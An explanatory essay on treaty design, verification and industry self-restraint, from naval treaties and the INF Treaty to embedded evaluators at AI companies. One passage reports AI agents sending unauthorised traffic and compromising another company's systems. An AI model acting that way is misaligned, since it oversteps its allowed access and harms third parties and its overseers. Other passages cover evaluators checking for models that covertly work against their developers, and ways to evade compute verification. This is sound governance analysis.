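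Parties sometimes disagree about whose absence matters. Pakistan, for example, cares far more about India's nuclear tests than Colombia does. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, addressed this by setting demanding conditions for taking effect but letting each country waive them for itself. Most countries waived them and were bound immediately. Argentina, Brazil and Chile held back and did not become full members until 1994, but this did not delay the others.

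Bellelli and colleagues describe a comparison of 55 environmental agreements in which those with participation thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications. But negotiators may be more willing to include a threshold when they already expect to meet it, which could explain part of the association.

### The naval treaties and the escalator clause

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signers agreed not to start building any for ten years. This ended an expensive race in the largest ships. The treaty limited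 cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not cap their number, so navies began building them up to that size.

The United States, Britain and Japan closed that gap in London in 1930 by limiting their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy, which were quarrelling over whether Italy could match the French fleet, did not accept these limits. Britain therefore had to consider two European navies that could build as many of these ships as they liked.

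Britain's answer was an escalator clause. If an outsider's new ships threatened a signer's security "in the opinion of that Party", the signer could exceed its limit after telling the others by how much and why. The others could then increase their own fleets in proportion. Britain could therefore accept limits based on what France and Italy were likely to build, rather than the most they might build. The clause also let Britain respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, and the United States and Japan would know the size of the response in advance. Their right to match it discouraged Britain from using the clause as an excuse to gain on them. In 1936 Britain invoked the clause to keep old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

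The clause could not help with a signer that rejected the limits themselves. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 1922 ratio from the start, and by 1934 the government was demanding equality with the United States and Britain. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all of them, so the ratios between the United States and Britain also lapsed at the end of 1936, though neither wanted to abandon them for a race with the other. Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936, after the others refused it parity.

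In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without ratios. It kept the limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship and lowered the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, but only if the other Washington signers accepted the smaller gun by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the gun limit returned to 16 inches. A separate clause let members exceed the tonnage limit if a country outside the treaty did. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was building no battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan declined, and in June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

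By then Japan had been building the *Yamato* for seven months. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Even the new limit was well below this because the three governments did not know the ship's specifications. They were sensible to treat Japan's silence as a reason to escalate, but they could not tell from it how far to raise the limit.

The offer of a 14-inch limit also gave Japan little that it wanted. Smaller guns for everyone would have preserved the numerical advantage of the American and British fleets, which Japan hoped to offset with individually stronger ships. Japanese planners expected the United States to be slow to match these ships, since American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal. The conditional promise failed because the other side preferred an arms race, as with the Soviet offer to stop testing in 1985.

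Permission to respond to a rival also did not shorten the time needed to build a response. Britain needed its new battleships quickly and ordered 14-inch guns for them in 1936, before it knew whether Japan would accept the limit. When the limit rose, changing the design would have taken too long. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, while the first American ship built to the 45,000-ton limit did so in February 1943.

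The escalator clause let the United States, Britain and France stay in a treaty with one another until the Second World War began, sharing their building plans and avoiding a race among themselves. It protected the signers against one another's reactions to an outsider, but it gave Japan, the outsider, no reason to stop building. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's might have given Japan a reason, but Japan was preparing for a possible war with its main trading partners and would have had reason to regard a ban as an attack.

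### How much notice to require

Withdrawal clauses serve two conflicting purposes. A right to leave makes a government more willing to join, because it can get out of a bad bargain. A notice period protects the remaining members by giving them time to prepare, and a longer period gives them more. Bellelli and colleagues report a study of two climate treaties that found that flexible terms encouraged ratification and partly offset the deterrent effect of strict obligations, though two treaties are too few to support a general rule.

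The right notice period depends on how long the other firms would need to catch up. Suppose the four firms' payoffs again build up month by month, and a firm needs four months to restart its project. If a pact requires six months' notice, the others can be ready when the leaver's obligations end. If it requires only one month, the leaver races alone for three months and earns 18, compared with 9 from joint restraint. These figures assume that the leaver does not begin preparing early, and that assumption is usually the weak one.

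The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It prepared during the notice period and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. Japan started designing the *Yamato* before it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. A notice period protects the other parties fully only if the treaty also restricts early work, or if they use the time to make the same preparations.

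Notice can also buy time for talks, even when it is too short for a country's neighbours to prepare a military response. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and, after negotiations with the United States, suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed only the one remaining day of notice to leave. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

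### Punishments worth carrying out

A threat protects a treaty only if the parties would still want to carry it out after a breach. If one of the four firms cheats, the other three would lose by resuming the race, so the cheater has reason to doubt that they will. Trade restrictions like those in the table would take away all of the cheater's 6, but each of the other three would still lose 0.5 by imposing them, so each would be tempted not to.

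Barrett argues that the ozone treaty avoided this problem because its members wanted the restrictions for their own sake. If they had limited CFCs at home and kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved abroad. They would have lost the benefit of their cuts, and their companies would have lost sales. Suppose each of the three loyal members would lose 1 from this movement, known as leakage. By restricting trade, a member gives up 0.5 but avoids losing 1. The threat is believable because the members would be better off carrying it out.

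The World Trade Organization can also authorize a punishment that mainly harms the offender. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect.

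By contrast, Barrett describes the main penalty under the Kyoto Protocol as self-inflicted. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But its limit for that next period also needed its agreement, so it could insist on one high enough to absorb the penalty. The members could also suspend an offender from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price for every buyer, and suspending a large buyer would lower it for every seller, so some members would always have a reason to object.

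Canada, whose 2005 emissions were about 30 percent above its target, avoided these penalties by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. It gave the required one year's notice in December 2011 and left two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

Harsher penalties might not have kept Canada in. Barrett observes that punishments tend to be less believable the more severe they are, and that countries expecting penalties may insist on weaker limits to avoid them. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention that preceded the Kyoto Protocol, and by his account compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any of them to cut emissions.

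## Verification and the speed of detection

A penalty deters cheating only if someone notices the breach while the penalty can still hurt the violator. Japan kept the size of the battleship *Yamato* secret, and software is far easier to hide. How good the checks must be depends on how much a party could gain by cheating and how long the parties expect the pact to matter.

### How likely detection has to be

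A simple model of a pact with no fixed last day puts a number on this. It makes five assumptions:

- Keeping the pact is worth c to each party in every period, such as a month or a quarter.
- A party that cheats in secret gets an extra g in every period in which it cheats.
- The others catch a cheat with probability p in each period.
- Each party values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d lies between 0 and 1.
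- Once the others catch a cheat, the pact ends and everyone gets 0 from then on.

Suppose a party cheats for one period and then goes back to keeping the pact. It gains g at once. With probability p, it loses everything the pact would have paid from the next period on. Seen from today, those payments are worth cd + cd² + cd³ and so on, which adds up to cd/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

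p × cd/(1 − d) ≥ g, or p ≥ g(1 − d)/(cd)

The party faces the same comparison in every later period, so the condition also rules out cheating that lasts longer. The table shows the condition for c = 1 and g = 2. In the second column, d represents the chance that the race is still undecided in the next period.

| d | Average number of periods still to come | Chance of detection needed in each period | Average time to detection, in periods |
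|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | No chance is high enough | – |

With these payoffs, the others must on average catch a cheat within half the time left in the race. Suppose each period is a quarter and the parties see a 30 percent chance each quarter that somebody will win outright. Then d is at most 0.7, and the pact will matter for about seven more months on average, so the others must catch a cheat within three and a half months on average. If d is below two-thirds, even certain detection cannot deter cheating, because a cheat gains 2 in one period, which is more than all it could lose later. Forecasts that the finish is near therefore make a pact harder to keep, even if they are wrong.

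The four firms from the earlier game need a lower chance of detection, because each gets 3 from joint restraint and gains only 3 more by cheating. The required chance is 0.11 when d is 0.9 and 0.43 when d is 0.7.

Real cheats would often be harder to deter than the formula implies, because they keep what they built. When d is 0.9, keeping the pact forever is worth 10. If a caught cheat still has a lead worth 5, the required chance of detection doubles from 0.22 to 0.44. When d is 0.7 and the lead is worth half as much as the pact, even certain detection cannot sustain restraint. False alarms also make cheating harder to deter, because they end pacts that everyone was keeping. If honest parties face a 5 percent risk of a false accusation in each period, the required chance at d = 0.9 rises from 0.22 to 0.37.

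### A treaty with inspectors and one without

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side declared where it kept its missiles and launchers, and the other side's inspectors counted them. Inspectors also watched the destruction and returned at short notice to sites that should have been empty. For 13 years each side kept a permanent post outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

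Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing the 9M729, the cruise missile that later led Washington to leave the treaty. American officials later said Russia had flown it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Russia denied any breach. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile early, since it wasn't made by the manufacturer at Votkinsk, where American inspectors had been stationed. But they would have given the two governments evidence to discuss beyond their competing claims.

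The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

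There were signs that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the outbreak the following year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western experts believed them. Firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

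Inspections account for only part of the difference. A ballistic missile needs a specialised factory and test flights that radar can follow, whereas a plant that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. Governments may also accept inspections mainly when they already intend to comply, as Gorbachev's probably did in 1987. Still, the biological case shows how long a large programme can survive when other states suspect it but have no right to inspect.

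### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that the main obstacle to arms control is verification. Inspections must reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but they may also show that rival where and how to attack. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even though both would gain from spending less on weapons.

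The detection condition shows how this happens. Suppose inspections expose each party to harm worth 0.5 in every period, which reduces the value of keeping the pact from 1 to 0.5. When d is 0.9, the required chance of detection rises from 0.22 to 0.44. More thorough inspections would raise the actual chance of detection, but if they also do more harm, they raise the required chance too, and for some rivals the actual chance never reaches the required one.

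Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the Cold War, the arms races between the world wars and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By their count, these contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Press reports in January 1999 said that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Even a government with no banned weapons left would have had a reason to obstruct such inspections. The trade-off cannot explain every failure. Japan left the naval treaties because it wanted a larger fleet, which no form of inspection would have changed.

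In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its negotiators objected that the visits would fail to catch cheats and would also expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. An inspection can have both faults if it reveals a lot of information that is irrelevant to whether the site complies with the treaty.

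Some checks can confirm compliance while revealing little else. The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on to make the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors could X-ray the canisters leaving the gate, but only enough to tell the two missiles apart. This let the Soviet Union show that it was keeping its promise without opening the missiles.

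### What outsiders could check in AI development

Most tools for checking an AI agreement are not yet ready for rivals to rely on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in a RAND report on international AI agreements, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into AI chips, two of separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three of methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also find promising approaches that need research and development before they can be used.

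Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This would help governments that need to act quickly, but it brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem, because an inspector inside a data centre may learn much more than a sealed device would report.

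| What outsiders could check | State of the method in late 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: sales records, location, built-in limits | Records exist; Nvidia has location software that customers may choose to install; tamper-proof limits are proposals | Smuggled chips, and chips that a company rents abroad |
| Data centres: satellite images, building permits | In use | Small sites, and what the chips inside are computing |
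| Power: grid records, meters on server racks | Records exist; meters that identify the type of work are in development | Private generators, and loads that an operator disguises |
| Training runs: network monitoring, rerunning samples | Small pilots | Work outside the monitored network |
| Staff: interviews, whistleblowers | Legal protection exists in some places, including California | Loyal staff, secret teams and work that AI agents do |
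| Internal practice: evaluators inside a company | First arrangements since October 2026 | Whatever the company withholds |

Rerunning samples is the most precise of these methods. Devices on the network cables record a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving the servers. The inspector then reruns random pieces of the work on trusted machines, using the code the company declared, and compares the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists what such tools might one day prove, for example that a set of chips is running only a model that has passed agreed tests. The company could keep its model, customer data and training data private.

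Inspectors can often learn enough from a small sample. If 1 percent of the work breaks the rules, an inspector who reruns 25 random pieces has a 22 percent chance of finding at least one violation, which is as much as the pact needs when d is 0.9. When d is 0.7, about 195 pieces are enough. These figures assume that the comparison never errs and that the company cannot keep any of its work out of the pool being sampled. The second assumption is harder to guarantee.

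Amodo, a hardware firm with an interest in selling these tools, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so it should produce better evidence than a vendor's demonstration.

Nuclear verification took a long time to develop. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about measuring Soviet explosions delayed ratification. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. Amodo cites that experiment as a model for AI. A government that expects to want an AI pact in 2028 would have to fund verification tools well before it knew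 the pact's terms.

### What the checks miss

A cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose that each of the six RAND layers has an independent 30 percent chance of catching a cheater in a given period. Together they catch it 88 percent of the time, just enough to sustain the pact when d is 0.7. If the cheater does not use the monitored chips, the three hardware layers cannot detect it and the chance falls to 66 percent. The layers are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a company that can silence its staff is probably careful with its hardware too.

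Covert computing is one such route. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, draw about 14 megawatts with their servers and cooling, no more than some factories use. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵. Today's largest data centres are far more powerful, but a hidden project starting from a strong existing model would not need to match them. MIRI's researchers worry about much smaller sites too, and proposed in 2025 that monitoring should begin with any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

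A second gap is that training can be hard to distinguish from customer use. Much current training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from its scores. These attempts look much like ordinary service to customers, so a company could generate them on chips it had declared for customer use only and train on the results elsewhere.

Algorithmic progress is the largest gap in verification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose computing power was frozen by an agreement would still gain as much in one year as if it had 2.8 times the chips. Experiments on better algorithms use chips, but they can be small and scattered among legitimate work. Inspectors also cannot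 search every document for the resulting idea, which may fit on a page.

Automation weakens the checks that depend on people. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, any of whom might have defected, as Pasechnik did. If AI agents did most of the work on a secret project, only a few people would need to know about it. Companies also struggle to see what their own agents are doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders with less access are unlikely to detect such activity any faster.

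### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every company training models at or near the highest current capability should admit a team of embedded evaluators. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei argued that this step would make pledges about pace verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

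Until then, outside testing often took place shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss risks that depend on how a company monitors its models during internal use.

Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report looser support from Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right", and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the direction was right but the details needed work. In late September several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to use independent external auditors or evaluators. That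 promise is weaker than Amodei's, since an auditor can be independent without having the same access as an employee.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

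OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. Its four assessors have narrower assignments.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged material; model architecture normally off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
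| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may approach freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models in internal use only |
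| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that standards for this work do not exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but notes that none covers the main task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

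Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a limited evaluator can still be useful. Apollo's staff cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. It lets readers know where there are gaps in the evidence, even though they cannot see the missing information.

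Evaluators also depend on the companies that admit them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement. METR has a stronger position at Anthropic because it can publish without the company's approval.

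### What evaluators could verify about pace

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei makes two promises about pace that evaluators can check. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It will also keep each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026) quotes this second promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and dismisses it as far too little.

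An evaluator with an employee's access should be able to check the dates. Computing schedules show when a large training run starts, and usage logs show which teams have used a new model. The evaluator could also see how the company divides its chips between safety work and building new models, and whether managers have reassigned staff as announced.

Deciding what counts as a breach would be harder. Somebody has to judge whether a model advances the frontier and whether research aims to improve the capabilities of later models. An engineer who used the new model to repair the software that runs the training cluster would speed up work on the next model without working on capabilities in any obvious sense. Detection could also be too slow. An evaluator's quarterly report could expose a breach of a 14-day waiting period, but it would come too late for a rival to respond within those 14 days.

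Evaluators also cannot observe what would have happened without the promise. During a six-week delay, researchers can improve their algorithms and data, then train a stronger model than originally planned. METR would have trouble measuring this because it normally cannot see model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. This is another trade-off between assurance and security, which Anthropic has resolved by withholding some of the best evidence about algorithmic progress.

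A company may not know its own pace very well either. METR (2026) found that the evidence in the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used models, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI might already be speeding up research substantially. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that some of the evidence was not public, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

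Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simpler measure, in which each laboratory publishes how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Evaluators could confirm both figures from internal records without disclosing technical details, much as the scanner at Votkinsk identified a missile without revealing its design. A laboratory could shorten its reported build time by redefining when building begins, so evaluators would have to apply the same definition at every laboratory.

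Rivals need this information more than the public does. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so a competitor that has promised to slow down "if Anthropic does" would have to accept METR's verdict without seeing those details. It might, since METR also works with OpenAI and depends on its reputation with both companies. A Chinese developer would have less reason to trust an American non-profit, and no evaluator can vouch for a company that has not given it access.

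The detection condition requires a sufficient chance of discovery in every period, including those after an assessment ends. A company that wanted to cheat could wait for the six-week or four-month pilot to finish, but it could not wait out a permanent team. The size of the team also matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

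Finding a breach does not stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. They note that bank supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only through later laws. In his second essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and let regulators block training runs. Until a government passes such a law, a developer that breaks its commitments can be penalized only by rivals, customers and staff who act on the evaluator's report.

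## Self-restraint agreements within an industry

Scientists and companies tried to police one another long before AI developers let evaluators in. In 1974 biologists paused some genetic experiments. Industry groups of chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and DNA suppliers later wrote standards for their members. Only the biologists agreed to stop an activity, while the companies agreed to take costly precautions, but both kinds of agreement create the same temptation to free-ride.

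### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the issue. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international conference.

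Berg and ten colleagues published their letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so that claim rests on the lack of any known breach.

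In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger, despite loud objections from a few. The conference led to the NIH guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH grants.

Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the letter's signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent it, so some of the leaders in the race stopped first. A biologist had little to gain from breaking the pause, because publishing the result would have exposed the breach. Most of the researchers also depended on public grants. The pause covered only a narrow set of experiments, and the conference was only seven months away.

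Commercial interests soon changed these conditions. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many said they would comply. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

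*Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, concludes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The insulin case fits this pattern, though it was academic scientists who broke the rule. The pause may also have prevented little harm. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

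### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect because most people, according to industry polls, did not distinguish one company from another. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Canadian industry began a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it.

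The American version began in October 1989 as a condition of membership in the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. By 2000 the association had expelled no company for falling short.

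King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than the many smaller companies outside. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories have had to file since 1987, with data on 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

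Members improved no faster than non-members. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, a test that relies only on the few firms that joined or left. The industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison to non-members.

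King and Lenox suggest an explanation more favourable to Responsible Care, which is that it may have turned public attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully. Release data also don't measure accidents, where members seem to have done better. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion hurts the company and makes the news, while routine emissions seldom do either.

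The association later tightened the programme. Its spokesman responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

### Joining for cover

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mostly attracts the parties its makers least want. A voluntary programme risks this if outsiders cannot see how members behave, because membership is then most valuable to companies with something to hide.

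Suppose that public suspicion costs a clean firm 4 a year and a dirty firm 16. The dirty firm could clean up for 10 a year and would then face the same suspicion as the clean one. Joining a programme costs 3 and gives a firm a badge. The badge halves the suspicion members face if nobody checks them, and removes it if inspectors check them and require them to clean up.

| Yearly cost to the firm | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
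|---|---|---|
| Stay out and change nothing | 4 | 16 |
| Stay out and clean up | – | 14 |
| Join without checks and change nothing | 5 | 11 |
| Join with checks, cleaning up if necessary | 3 | 13 |

With no programme, the dirty firm cleans up its operations. If the programme has no checks, the dirty firm joins and keeps polluting, while the clean firm stays out. The programme then leads to more pollution than having no programme would, until outsiders realise that membership is not evidence that a firm is clean. With checks, both firms join and the dirty one cleans up.

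King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than other firms of their size and type. But most of the 130 members in 1990 probably belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so few can have joined to use the program as cover. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though by a smaller margin. Firms that left the association were dirtier than those that stayed out, too.

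Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting firms tended to join those with no explicit penalties for members. The forest and paper industry's programme, which could expel members for breaking its code, avoided this problem. The result matches what the example predicts, though four programmes is a small sample.

### Inspections by other nuclear operators

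In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an early account, gives its first budget as $11 million a year and describes plans to inspect every participating plant every year. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO set standards for running a reactor but did not limit how much power the utilities generated. It sent teams, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to check whether each plant met the standards. It kept its ratings from the public but told the utilities' chief executives how their plants compared.

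*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why the utilities accepted this. The main reason it gives is that, after Three Mile Island, each company believed one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

The law and the insurance market reinforced that belief. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when the costs of an accident exceed the damaged plant's own insurance, every other operator must contribute, today more than 150 million dollars per reactor. The commentator Jack Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance. A utility that neglected safety therefore put the others' money as well as their reputation at risk, and the others had a way to penalize it.

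The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed INPO's inspectors, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could also bypass a plant's managers and go to their superiors. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's senior management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left.

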